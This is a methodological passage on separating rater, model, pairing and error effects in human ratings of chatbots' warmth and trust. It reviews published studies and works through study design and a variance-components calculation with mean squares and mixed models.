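*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* tested how far deliberate changes in a model's behaviour can move ratings of its warmth. In the study, 58 participants talked to nine versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, each instructed to combine one of three levels of warmth with one of three levels of competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised the chatbot's warmth rating by 2.8 points out of 7. Going from minimal to maximal competence also raised its warmth rating, by 0.9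 points, and more warmth made it seem slightly more competent. There was no sign of a trade-off between the two qualities, even though participants rated both in the same questionnaire, a format that seemed to make people trade them off in Judd and colleagues' study of faces.

The paper doesn't report variance shares, but by a rough calculation from its averages and standard errors, the nine versions account for about 48% of the variation within each participant's warmth ratings. Their share of the total variation must be smaller, because the total also includes differences between participants, so 48% is an approximate upper limit.

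Participants had two conversations with each version but filled in the questionnaire only after the second, so the pairing effect can't be separated from error. If they had rated the chatbot after every conversation, the same 18 conversations would have produced two ratings of each version instead of one.

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), an earlier study of computer players in a game, suggests a similar upper limit. People found agents that gave weight to their partner's score much warmer than selfish ones. Judging from the test statistic, this design choice accounted for about 48% of the variation in perceived warmth that the rest of the analysis left unexplained. Whether an agent acted steadily or erratically accounted for only 6% of the corresponding variation in perceived competence.

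Both studies made their systems differ on purpose, and few companies would release a chatbot instructed to be as cold as possible. The model share for warmth among chatbots on the market is therefore probably well below 48%. Automatic text classifiers can compare the default warmth of these chatbots by scoring the wording of their answers, but the scores can't be used to estimate any of the three shares because no human rates the answers.

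### Trust

How much people trust a system depends strongly on whether it works. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a widely used 12-item trust questionnaire on 270 people. Each read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. In one version of the phone-plan story, the assistant's recommendation worked out well, while in the other it left the customer in a six-month contract with poor reception and too little data.

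Whether the system performed well or badly accounted for about 40% of the variance in trust in the car and 48% for each of the other two systems. Which of the three applications people read about accounted for only about 4% of the variance in the whole sample. The "model share" in this experiment is therefore very large or very small depending on whether one compares a working system with a failing one or a car with an app.

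Each participant read about only one system, so this nested design can't separate the rater effect, the pairing effect and error in the remaining variation. It does offer indirect evidence about the rater effect. People who said they generally trust machines reported more trust in the systems that had performed well, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.67, but the correlations were close to zero for systems that had performed badly. General trust in other people did not significantly predict trust in any of the three systems. At least for trust, then, a rater's generosity towards AI may not just reflect a general tendency to be generous.

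That pattern also complicates the rating equation, which adds the same rater effect to every system. If trusting people are generous only to systems that work, part of what looks like a rater effect in a study of working systems will show up as pairing effects in a study that also includes faulty ones.

In the experiment with the nine versions of Gemini, competence also mattered more for trust than warmth did. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for warmth. By the same rough calculation as before, the nine versions account for about 38% of the variation within each participant's trust ratings, which is again an upper limit on the model share.

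The evidence from people with professional expertise is less direct. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians each judge an AI's recommendations for 21 invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Measured characteristics of the clinicians and cases explained 17.6% of the variance in trust. Adding an effect for each clinician and each case raised this to 50%.

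A rater share can't be calculated from these figures. The 32 points added by the second step combine clinician and case effects. The first 17.6% also mixes the two, since it covers both a clinician's intention to use AI and whether the recommendation was correct. A model share can't be calculated either, because all the recommendations came from what participants took to be one AI. Wrong recommendations received 0.8 points less trust out of 7 than correct ones, but this is a difference between the outputs of one system.

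The clinicians learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and their trust in one recommendation predicted their trust in the next. A clinician's last impression may carry over into the next rating, so successive ratings may not work as independent repeats.

### Several models, with repeats

A limited search found no study that has people judge several AI systems, repeats the judgments and reports all three shares. The closest design is in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, where Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict people's trust in an automated system from electrical signals in the brain. Ten people monitored simulated satellite images for troop movements with the help of four versions of the system, which differed in accuracy and in how natural their explanations were. Everyone used every version in four trials of about 11 minutes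 and reported their trust on a slider every 30 seconds.

This is a crossed design with repeats, and it should have produced more than 3,000 trust ratings. Qin and colleagues show the ratings for each person and version but don't calculate variance shares. More accurate and better-explained versions tended to earn more trust, but some people's trust hardly changed between versions while other people's changed a lot, which is consistent with pairing effects.

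Even a full analysis would leave some doubt about the pairing share, because each person used each version on a single day. Someone who trusted one version unusually little may have disliked it or slept badly, and either would affect all four trials. The 30-second ratings are also not independent repeats. In one trial, a person's trust ranged across 76% of the scale, while in another it stayed within 15%, so how much ratings change within a trial depends heavily on the person and the trial. With only four versions, any estimate of how much systems differ in general would be very imprecise.

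The table below lists what each study can contribute. Shares marked "at most" are rough ceilings.

| Study | Quality judged | Rater share | Model share | Pairing share | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Quality of advice | 26–29% | None (texts: 18–19%) | Not separated from error | More than one AI model; repeats of the same text |
| Festor and colleagues | Empathy | 18–32% | None (texts: 8–22%) | Not separated from error | As above |
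| Homan and colleagues | Safety | 59% jointly with conversations | None | Not separated from error | More than one chatbot; separate rater and conversation shares |
| Narayanan | Quality of summaries | Not estimated | Experts 18–34%, crowdworkers about 1% (of panel averages) | Not estimated | An analysis of individual raters' scores |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Preference between stories | Cancels out in each choice | Not reported | Not reported | The size of readers' leans; more readers |
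| *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* | Warmth | Not reported | At most 48% | Not reported | Variance shares |
| *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* | Warmth | Not reported | At most 48% | Not separated from error | A rating after each conversation |
| *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* | Trust | Not reported | At most 38% | Not separated from error | As above |
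| McGrath and colleagues | Trust | Not separated from error | 40–48% (good against bad performance) | Not separated from error | Raters who judge more than one system |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Trust | 50% jointly with cases and measured predictors | None | Not separated from error | More than one AI; separate clinician and case shares |
| Qin and colleagues | Trust | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Variance shares; each version on more than one day |

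## Designing a study that can separate the effects

Most of the gaps in the table above come from how the researchers collected the ratings, so better analysis can't fill them. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, the first question in choosing a statistical model is whether the design can separate the sources of variation. If the design leaves two sources inseparable, no later test can separate them. Many of the fixes take little extra effort, but only if the evaluator makes them before collecting the first rating.

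### Crossed or nested raters

In a crossed design, the same people rate several models. In a nested design, each model has its own raters. Nesting is convenient because each person does one short task and never compares one model with the last. The cost is that the rating equation loses a term. The difference can be written as two equations, adapted here from ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*. The brackets hold whatever a single rating per pair leaves mixed together:

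> crossed: rating = mean + rater effect + model effect + (pairing effect + error)
>
> nested: rating = mean + model effect + (rater effect + pairing effect + error)

If the evaluator assigns people to models at random, a nested comparison is fair on average but noisy. Suppose rater effects have a standard deviation of one point, and two identical chatbots each get 25 raters of their own. The average generosity of a panel of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the two chatbots will typically seem to differ by around a quarter of a point only because different people rated them. If the same people rate both chatbots, their generosity cancels out.

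Without random assignment, using larger panels doesn't reduce the risk of mistaking a difference between raters for a difference between models. A company that asks its own customers to rate its chatbot, and compares the result with a rival's customer survey, may only be measuring which company has the more generous customers. The ratings alone can't reveal this, because more generous customers and a better chatbot would produce the same gap. One check is to have a second panel rate the same version of the chatbot. If the two panels' averages differ by as much as the chatbots' averages do, the ranking is little evidence that one chatbot is better than another.

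Nesting is sometimes unavoidable. For example, few people could spend three months with one companion chatbot and then start afresh with another. When nesting is unavoidable, it helps to have everyone also rate one shared chatbot in a short session, to show how generously each panel rates.

Studies of a single model can't isolate the rater effect, even with repeats, and they can't show whether people would respond the same way to another model. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) partly addresses this by repeating a live-conversation study with a different model. In the first round, 287 people were assigned to talk to GPT-4o, and in the second, 309 were assigned to Claude Opus 4.6. A result that appears in both rounds is not peculiar to one model. But the rounds had different participants, so any difference in their results could come from the people or the models.

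Two models are also far too few to show how much models differ in general. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers who repeat a study draw new samples of both stimuli and people, because the original result may depend on peculiarities of the original stimuli. For a claim about chatbots in general, the chatbots are the stimuli. Adding raters doesn't make up for having few chatbots, because even with unlimited raters, the chance of detecting a real effect can't exceed a limit that depends on the sample of chatbots, and that limit can be low.

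An evaluator who only wants to compare five particular chatbots doesn't have this problem, but should say that the conclusions apply only to those five. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows how much the scope of a claim can matter. In that study, three language models did the rating. The generalizability coefficient, which measures how dependable the averaged scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when the three models stood for any capable model and 0.98 when they stood only for themselves. The higher figure is valid only for claims about ratings by those three models.

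### Repeats, and what should change between them

Stanford AIMS Lab simulated right-or-wrong answers, so the true size of each component was known. The interaction in this simulation corresponds to the pairing effect. With one trial per combination, like a single judgment per pair, the estimated interaction was far too large, and it approached the true value only as the number of trials per combination grew.

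If each person judged each model only once, a large "interaction" or "individual preference" component in a published analysis includes error.

A second rating can separate the pairing effect from error only if it is independent of the first, and there are several ways to get an independent rating. The analysis counts whatever changes between the two ratings as error and whatever stays the same as part of the pairing effect.

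| Second judgment | Counted as error | Still mixed with the pairing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same saved conversation, minutes later | Slips in answering | Mood, memory of the first answer, liking for that one conversation |
| Same saved conversation, on a later day | Slips and mood | Liking for that one conversation |
| New conversation from the same prompt, same day | Slips and chance variation in the model's text | Mood, liking for how the model handles that prompt |
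| New conversation from a new prompt, on a later day | All of these | Little, if the evaluator supplies the prompts |

Most evaluators want to know whether Lena will still prefer Alder next week when she asks it something else, and the last row fits that question. It also gives the largest error and doesn't show where that error comes from. To find out, an evaluator can give different types of repeat to different raters.

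The simplest option is to repeat the same text, which researchers did in two recent studies of AI-written answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. The average change was a third of a point or less.

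Preferences seem to be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and compared the same stored pairs of responses, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The two sessions would agree this often if everyone had a settled preference in every pair and expressed it correctly four times out of five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). With only ten people, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Judgments of "slightly better" were less consistent than stronger ones, and the researchers left them out when they tested models. That makes sense for training data, but a study of variance shares has to keep them, because dropping weak preferences would make people's tastes look stronger and steadier than they are.

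Only ten people out of a much larger group repeated their judgments, but in principle a subset is enough. The evaluator needs repeats to estimate the size of the error, and a random fifth of the raters can provide that estimate for everyone. Because people who volunteer to return may be more careful than the rest, it is better to choose the subset at random and pay them enough to come back.

Some measures of consistency can be mistaken for repeat measurements. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had people both rate and rank four models after talking to them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Both answers refer to the same conversations, a few minutes apart, so a bad mood or an unusually good conversation would affect both. The figure therefore mostly shows how much the answer format matters.

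The same experiment does, however, have a crossed design with repeats, and it is far larger than the ten-person trust experiment by Qin and colleagues. Each of its 530 participants talked to all four models in each of four trials. Each trial covered a different kind of topic, and the models had new anonymous labels every time. The published analysis gives each participant a single level of generosity and doesn't report a pairing share, but the researchers have released the data, so others could estimate one. That estimate would apply to a narrow set of models, since three of the four were versions of the same small Llama model. It would also include the effects of any passing mood, because the whole experiment took 52 minutes on average.

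### Fixed, sampled or user-chosen prompts

Differences in prompts can create a pairing effect even when raters have the same taste. Suppose everybody agrees that Alder is good with spreadsheets and poor at personal advice, and that Birch is the reverse. Ruth always asks about spreadsheets, and Lena always asks for advice.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (spreadsheets) | 6 | 4 |
| Lena (advice) | 4 | 6 |

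Both women have an average score of 5, and so do both chatbots, so the rater and model effects are zero and all the variation looks like a pairing effect. Repeating the ratings would give the same pattern, because Ruth would bring another spreadsheet next week. But if the two women swapped prompts, each would prefer the other chatbot, so the variation comes from their prompts.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem with its own data, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chose what to discuss with 21 models. For example, men may ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 may be weak on that subject, so men would seem to dislike GPT-4. Topics did differ somewhat between groups. Older people, for instance, talked more about travel and elections than younger people did. Model rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on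 controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern.

Topic probably doesn't fully explain the differences in people's ratings. When different people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they still rated the answers differently. But each person saw answers from up to four of the 21 models, so they weren't all rating the same text. *PRISM-X*, where everyone talked to the same four types of model, found no significant evidence that people's preferences between the models depended on the kind of topic. That may be because closely related models have similar strengths, in which case topic would matter more in a comparison of chatbots from different companies.

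There are three ways to choose the prompts:

- **Fixed prompts** are the same short list for everyone. They remove topic as an explanation for differences between raters, but the results apply only to that list. With five prompts, a model that happens to handle two of them well gets a higher model effect than it deserves.
- **Sampled prompts** come at random from a large pool, ideally of real users' questions. If several raters see each prompt and every model answers it, the analysis can estimate a separate effect for prompts. The raters may not care about the questions, though, and someone with no spreadsheet of their own is a poor judge of help with one.
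- **User-chosen prompts** are the most realistic. They show which chatbot serves a person best in practice, whatever the reason, and a company deciding which chatbot to offer to whom may need nothing more. But the pairing effect then includes topic. So does the rater effect, because a person who asks hard questions will give every chatbot lower ratings.

A study can give each person some prompts from a shared pool and let them write the others. If Lena prefers Alder with both sets of prompts, her preference doesn't depend on what she likes to ask about. If she prefers it only with her own prompts, the cause may be her topics or the way Alder responds to her.

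In longer conversations, the evaluator must also decide who controls the later messages. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, sent every message a participant wrote to two models at once. They argue that separate conversations would make the comparison unfair, because a brief factual answer and a long tutorial invite different follow-up questions. However, a follow-up written with one answer in mind may make little sense as a reply to the other. In *PRISM-X*, people sent one opening prompt to all four models, chose their favourite response, and then continued separately with each model. This design seems better for separating effects, since the first choice comes from identical input and the later ratings from natural conversation. The four models ranked in the same order at both points, so letting the conversations diverge did not change the overall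 result.

### Judging one's own conversations and other people's

Even with shared prompts, a pairing effect in live conversation can come from the rater's taste or from the chatbot adapting to the rater. Having raters judge saved conversations instead rules out adaptation as a cause, but the study then can't measure adaptation, which matters to users.

A few studies have collected both kinds of rating. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had three outside readers rate each of 1,920 conversations that users had held with four older chatbots while role-playing emotional situations. The readers' ratings correlated with the users' at only 0.32. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that readers miss much of what users experience.

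The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because the readers hardly agreed with one another either (Krippendorff's alpha for the overall rating was 0.11). If two readers' ratings correlate at roughly that level, a fourth reader's ratings would correlate at only about 0.17 with the average of the first three. On this rough calculation, users agreed with the readers better than another reader would have.

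A better argument for live ratings is that they separated the chatbots more clearly. Judging from the test statistics, the choice of chatbot accounted for about 32% of the variation in users' rankings that the rest of the analysis left unexplained, compared with 13% in the readers' rankings. Some of that gap could be due to the readers, who were crowdworkers recruited later. The researchers had to reject a quarter of the crowdworkers' assignments.

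*Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023) reports a similar arrangement, in which people rated their own conversation with a moderator bot and four others then rated the transcript. It explains that this was done because one person's conversation with a bot "may be wildly different" from another's. In both studies, however, the participants and the readers were different people, so a gap between their ratings could come from different tastes, the experience of taking part, or chance.

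To separate taste from adaptation, the same people would have to judge both their own conversations and other people's. A limited search found no study that does this, so the following design is a proposal:

1. Each rater talks to every chatbot without knowing which is which, and rates each conversation straight afterwards.
2. The evaluator removes names and personal details from the transcripts.
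3. A week later, each rater reads and rates a mixture of their own conversations and other people's, covering all the chatbots.

Six raters who each talk to three chatbots produce 18 conversations. If each rater then reads their own three and six by other people, every conversation gets three readings. A real study would need many such groups. For any one chatbot, the results form a table of readers against writers. This resembles the table from a round robin in which people judge one another, except that the diagonal is filled, because raters also read their own conversations.

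Suppose Lena talked to Alder and rated it higher than the rater and model effects predict. The table below shows which other ratings of Alder should also be higher than predicted, depending on the reason.

| Reason for Lena's high rating | Lena reads her own conversation | Lena reads Ruth's | Ruth reads Lena's | Ruth reads her own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena likes Alder's manner | Higher | Higher | As predicted | As predicted |
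| Alder behaves better towards Lena | Higher | As predicted | Higher | As predicted |
| The value is personal to Lena | Higher | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted |
| Talking to Alder was pleasant at the time | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted | As predicted |

The study needs to compare Alder with the other chatbots. If Ruth finds all of Lena's conversations good, the reason may be that Lena is interesting to talk to, in which case Ruth's judgments would not be evidence of Alder's quality.

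The third row is the weak point of the design. Alder might adapt to Lena by giving her advice that fits her life so well that only she can see its value, but this would look the same as a fondness for her own conversations. The design can therefore identify only adaptation that other people recognise, which sets a lower limit on total adaptation. The evaluator must also get people's consent for strangers to read their conversations, and knowing this may make them write less openly, which would reduce the adaptation that the study is trying to measure.

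If a chatbot remembers its users, raters are no longer judging identical copies of it, and a rater's repeated conversations are not independent, because later ones draw on earlier ones. An evaluator can switch memory off or study it as a separate condition. *PRISM-X* took the second approach, comparing a model trained on each participant's own past ratings with one trained on everybody's. The individually trained model scored only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale. That is the average benefit of one method on a small model, so more capable chatbots could adapt more.

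### Blinding and order

If raters can see a chatbot's name, its maker's reputation can affect their ratings. A reputation that all raters share will raise or lower the model effect, while a rater's personal loyalty will show up as a pairing effect. Repeating the ratings won't expose that loyalty, because it lasts from one rating to the next. Hiding the names solves this, but chatbots sometimes mention their own name or maker, so the evaluator also has to search the transcripts. Showing the names can be justified if the study is about products as people actually encounter them. By showing the names to only half of the raters, the evaluator could measure how much of each effect depends on reputation.

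Reusing labels such as "Model A" during a study can also bias ratings. A person who liked Model A in the first conversation might expect to like it in the second, which would make the two ratings more similar than they should be. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues assigned new labels in each trial.

The order of the models matters for similar reasons. If everyone meets Alder first, any tendency to rate the first chatbot generously becomes part of Alder's model effect. Giving each rater a random order fixes that, but if Lena meets Alder first and Ruth meets it last, the advantage of going first looks like a pairing effect between Lena and Alder. If the evaluator uses the same order in the repeat, that pairing effect will also look stable. The order should change between repeats, as it did in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, and the evaluator should record it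 so that the analysis can include a term for position.

### When there are too many models for each rater

A rater can't hold two proper conversations with each of 20 chatbots in one session, so a study can use an incomplete design, in which each rater judges only some of the models. This works well if the subsets overlap. In simulations, ten Hove and colleagues found that poor reliability estimates came mainly from having few raters. They also found that leaving out ratings by design reduced most of this problem, because a study can then use more raters for the same number of ratings.

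The sets of chatbots shown to different groups of raters need to overlap. If half of the raters see chatbots A, B and C and the other half see D, E and F, we can't tell whether D is better than A or just had more generous raters. The study is crossed within each half and nested between them. Software may still produce a single ranking of all six chatbots, based on the assumption that the two groups of raters are equally generous on average.

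Seven chatbots allow an especially neat arrangement, with seven lists of three:

> ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC

Seven chatbots can be divided into seven lists of three, so that each chatbot is on three lists and every pair appears together on exactly one. With ten raters per list, 70 people judge three chatbots each, and each chatbot gets 30 raters. If raters have two conversations with each chatbot on their list, each person has six conversations instead of the 14 needed to cover all seven chatbots. For other numbers of chatbots, random subsets are usually good enough as long as the evaluator checks that every pair appears together often.

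*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) used a simple design in which 500 people each rated four to eight texts without knowing who had written them. The 593 responses were written by humans or by one of three models. Everyone saw at least one response by a human and one by a model, and each response received at least four ratings. The analysis includes effects for the writer, the rater and the response, but not for a rater's liking for a particular writer. The data could support a rough estimate of that effect, since anyone who rated more than four responses saw at least one of the four kinds of writer more than once.

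Whether a study collects a rating should not depend on how much the rater liked the model. In the PRISM dataset, participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt and then continued only with the model they had rated highest. Only the opening ratings are suitable for estimating all the effects, because they come from random subsets of the models, with the average person seeing 14 of the 21 in total. The later ratings cover only each person's favourite at the time.

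Petrova and colleagues used an adaptive algorithm that chose the pairs of models whose result was hardest to predict. This is an efficient way to rank 28 models, but it rarely compares strong models with weak ones. A person's preference for a generally weak model over a strong one is good evidence of a pairing effect, and an adaptive design gives people few chances to express that preference. A study meant to measure variance shares should therefore assign at least some of its comparisons at random.

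### The answer format

A single question is a noisy measure of a broad quality such as warmth. Asking several questions is better, partly because it shows whether a pairing effect is specific to one wording. But it can't replace repeating the ratings on another day, because the rater's mood affects all the answers from one sitting.

The choice of scale determines which effects the data can contain. Rankings have no rater effect, because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. Ratings keep the rater effect and show finer differences. In *PRISM-X*, the small advantage of individual training was significant in the ratings but not in the rankings. Agreement between formats is also limited. People's highest-rated model was the one they said they would pay the most for 72% of the time. Agreement between stated preferences and behaviour, such as which model people spoke to first, was only about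 30% to 39%.

People also need a way to say that they see no difference. Petrova and colleagues allowed ties, and participants called the two models equal in 65% of comparisons of trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of comparisons overall. An ordinary chat may give people little evidence for judging safety. Without a tie option, most of those answers would have been guesses, which would have looked like widespread disagreement about trust.

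*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related problem, in which a rater finds more than one answer reasonable but may give only one. Suppose two groups of 100 people must say whether a chatbot's reply is warm, yes or no. In the first group, 50 people are sure that it is and 50 are sure that it isn't. In the second, everyone thinks either answer is reasonable and picks one at random. Both groups split about 50–50, but only people in the first group really disagree with each other.

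Guerdan and colleagues describe rating as a two-step process. Each rater has a set of answers they would stand by after careful thought. Inattention may change that set, and the rater then picks one answer from it. They prove that even if raters make no errors, the evaluator can recover the original sets from the single answers only if the answer options cover every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" for raters who find both answers reasonable, or letting them tick both.

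In simulations of choosing an automatic judge to replace human raters, one rating per item with complete options worked as well as three ratings per item with forced choices. The only other evidence is a case study of toxic online comments, which relied on an assumption about how often people would have ticked more than one answer. Nobody seems to have measured the distortion from forced choices in ratings of chatbots.

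How doubt affects the variance shares depends on how raters resolve it. If they choose at random, their answers will change from one occasion to the next, and repeated ratings will allow the analysis to correctly assign that variation to error. But some raters may always say yes when in doubt, which would appear as a rater effect, as if they found all chatbots warmer than other raters do. Guerdan and colleagues assume that everyone resolves doubt in the same way, so their analysis doesn't cover this case. A seven-point scale is less restrictive than yes or no, but a 4 can still mean either "moderately warm" or "warm in places and cold in others". Asking raters how sure they are would help to tell these apart.

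Finally, the study should include a few questions with obvious answers to check that raters are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, some pairs consisted of two identical responses, and annotators gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Such questions test attention better than agreement with the majority does, because filtering on agreement would remove raters with unusual tastes.

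### Which designs identify which effects

The checklist assumes that the evaluator hides the models' names, varies their order and uses ratings unless the table says otherwise.

| Design | Rater effect | Model effect | Pairing effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one rating per person | Mixed with pairing and error | No | Mixed with rater and error | Mixed with rater and pairing |
| One model, with repeats | Mixed with pairing | No | Mixed with rater | Yes |
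| Nested, one rating per person | Mixed with pairing and error | Yes, if assignment is random | Mixed with rater and error | Mixed with rater and pairing |
| Nested, with repeats | Mixed with pairing | Yes, if assignment is random | Mixed with rater | Yes |
| Crossed, one rating per pair | Yes | Yes | Mixed with error | Mixed with pairing |
| Crossed, repeats of one saved text per model | Yes | Mixed with the quality of that text | Mixed with liking for that text | Yes |
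| Crossed, repeats with user-chosen prompts | Mixed with difficulty of topics | Yes, for the topics users bring | Mixed with topic | Yes |
| Crossed, repeats with new shared prompts on another day | Yes | Yes | Yes, taste and adaptation together | Yes |
| The same, plus readings of own and other people's conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes, with taste and visible adaptation apart | Yes |
| Crossed, overlapping subsets of models | As in the complete design | As in the complete design | As in the complete design | As in the complete design |
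| Crossed, subsets that don't overlap | Only within each group | Only within each group | Only within each group, and only with repeats | Only with repeats |
| Choices between two models, with repeats | No | Differences only | Differences only | Yes |

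## Estimating the effects and sizing the study, with a worked example

Suppose an evaluator asks 40 people to rate the warmth of eight chatbots from 1 to 7. Each person has two conversations with each chatbot, on different days and with prompts from a large shared pool, and rates every conversation. That gives 40 × 8 × 2 = 640 ratings. The same arithmetic works for any crossed design with repeats.

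### From mean squares to variance shares

The traditional way to divide the variation in the ratings among its sources is analysis of variance. It produces a mean square for each source, which is a sum of squared distances divided by the number of distances that can vary freely. For the raters, the evaluator averages each person's 16 ratings and squares the distance of each average from the grand mean. The evaluator adds up the 40 squares, multiplies the sum by 16 because each average stands for 16 ratings, and divides by 39. The mean square for the models is calculated the same way from eight averages of 80 ratings each.

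The interaction mean square uses the average of the two ratings in each rater-model pair, minus the value predicted from the rater's and the model's averages. The error mean square uses only the difference between the two ratings in each pair.

As in the example with nine ratings, a person's average includes some special likings and luck as well as generosity, so the first three mean squares need a correction. The last column of the table below gives what each mean square contains on average, where each name stands for a variance.

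| Source | Mean square | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 9.20 | error + 2 × pairing + 16 × rater |
| Models | 17.20 | error + 2 × pairing + 80 × model |
| Interaction | 1.20 | error + 2 × pairing |
| Error | 0.60 | error |

The next step is to set each mean square equal to its contents and solve, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the method of moments. It is easiest to start at the bottom of the table:

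- Error variance = 0.60
- Pairing variance = (1.20 − 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.30
- Rater variance = (9.20 − 1.20) ÷ 16 = 0.50
- Model variance = (17.20 − 1.20) ÷ 80 = 0.20

The four variances add up to 1.60, and dividing each by this total gives the variance shares.

| Source | Variance | Share | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.50 | 31% | 0.71 |
| Models | 0.20 | 12.5% | 0.45 |
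| Pairing | 0.30 | 19% | 0.55 |
| Error | 0.60 | 37.5% | 0.77 |

The models have the largest mean square but the smallest variance, because the mean square multiplies their variance by 80. A significance test compares 17.20 with 1.20 and would leave almost no doubt that the chatbots differ in warmth. But the test does not measure how much they differ, and here the choice of chatbot accounts for only an eighth of the variation.

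If each person had talked to each chatbot only once, the estimated rater and model variances would be the same on average, but the pairing effect and error would merge into a single variance of 0.90, or 56% of the total. Treating all of that as taste would overstate taste's share, which is 19%, and would raise the beholder index, which compares private with shared taste, from 0.60 to 0.82. An evaluator with single ratings should call the merged component a residual, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does for 14,400 automatic essay scores with one score per combination of conditions.

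### The same analysis as a mixed model

Most researchers now estimate the variances with a mixed-effects model, often in lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The formula for this study is:

```
rating ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | model) + (1 | rater:model)
```

The 1 stands for the grand mean. Each term in brackets adds a set of effects whose variance the software estimates, and the remaining variation is the error. The default method, restricted maximum likelihood, estimates the variances by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

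With complete data, the two methods give much the same answer. Leder and colleagues got nearly identical variances from both in their study of art and faces. For the simulated ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the results matched to three decimal places. The mixed model handles missing ratings better. Deleting 3% of the simulated ratings at random changed none of the variances by more than 0.001.

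Every row of the data needs a code that identifies the rater, but *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that public datasets often omit these codes. It also found that allowing for variation between raters produced higher p-values, so ignoring this variation can make differences between systems look more certain than they are.

If the two conversations take place on different days, the evaluator can add terms for the day. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* does this for images that people rated more than once, with one term for the occasion and others for its interactions with the person and the image. In an evaluation of chatbots, the interaction between rater and day would capture days on which a rater gave everything a low rating. These terms may be small, as they were for Leder and colleagues (about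 2% to 4% of the variance in total).

Prompts need three more terms:

```
rating ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | model) + (1 | prompt)
           + (1 | rater:model) + (1 | rater:prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)
```

The prompt term covers requests that get higher-rated answers from every chatbot. The model-by-prompt term covers a chatbot's particular strengths, such as giving warm answers about bereavement but brisk ones about job interviews. The rater-by-prompt term covers people who give high ratings to any answer on a favourite subject.

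The software can't separate these terms from the others if the study has only one prompt. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training course from the educational measurement association NCME, calls this "the problem of one".

### Negative estimates and wide intervals

The subtraction in the method of moments can produce a negative variance estimate. Suppose the eight chatbots were almost equally warm and their mean square came out at 0.90. The estimated model variance would be (0.90 − 1.20) ÷ 80 = −0.004, but a true variance can't be negative. Such estimates arise by chance, and when the true variance is zero, roughly half of all studies will get one.

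Researchers usually report negative variance estimates as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sensibly keeps the negative values while solving for the other variances and replaces them with zero only at the end. Mixed-model software generally doesn't allow negative variances, so it returns zero and warns of a "singular fit". Either way, a reported zero means the study couldn't detect any variance, but the true variance may still be above zero. Anyone averaging estimates from several studies should ask for the original negative values, because replacing them with zeros makes the average too high.

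The number of raters and models determines how precise the other estimates are. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.87 for the rater variance and 0.19 to 0.41 for the pairing variance. The interval for the model variance is wider, at 0.08 to 0.88, because there are only eight models. The model share could therefore be from about 5% to 38%. Recruiting more raters would hardly narrow the interval for the model variance, which would still be 0.09 to 0.83 with an unlimited number of raters.

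The estimate is much less precise with fewer models. With three models and the same mean squares, the upper limit would be about 8.5, close to 9, the largest variance possible on a seven-point scale. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* reports a similarly wide interval for three language models that acted as raters, with an estimated variance in severity of 0.077 and an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

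These intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it, so the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" is misleading. Leder and colleagues gave this as their reason for reporting no standard errors or intervals, but readers need some idea of the precision, which an asymmetric interval can give them.

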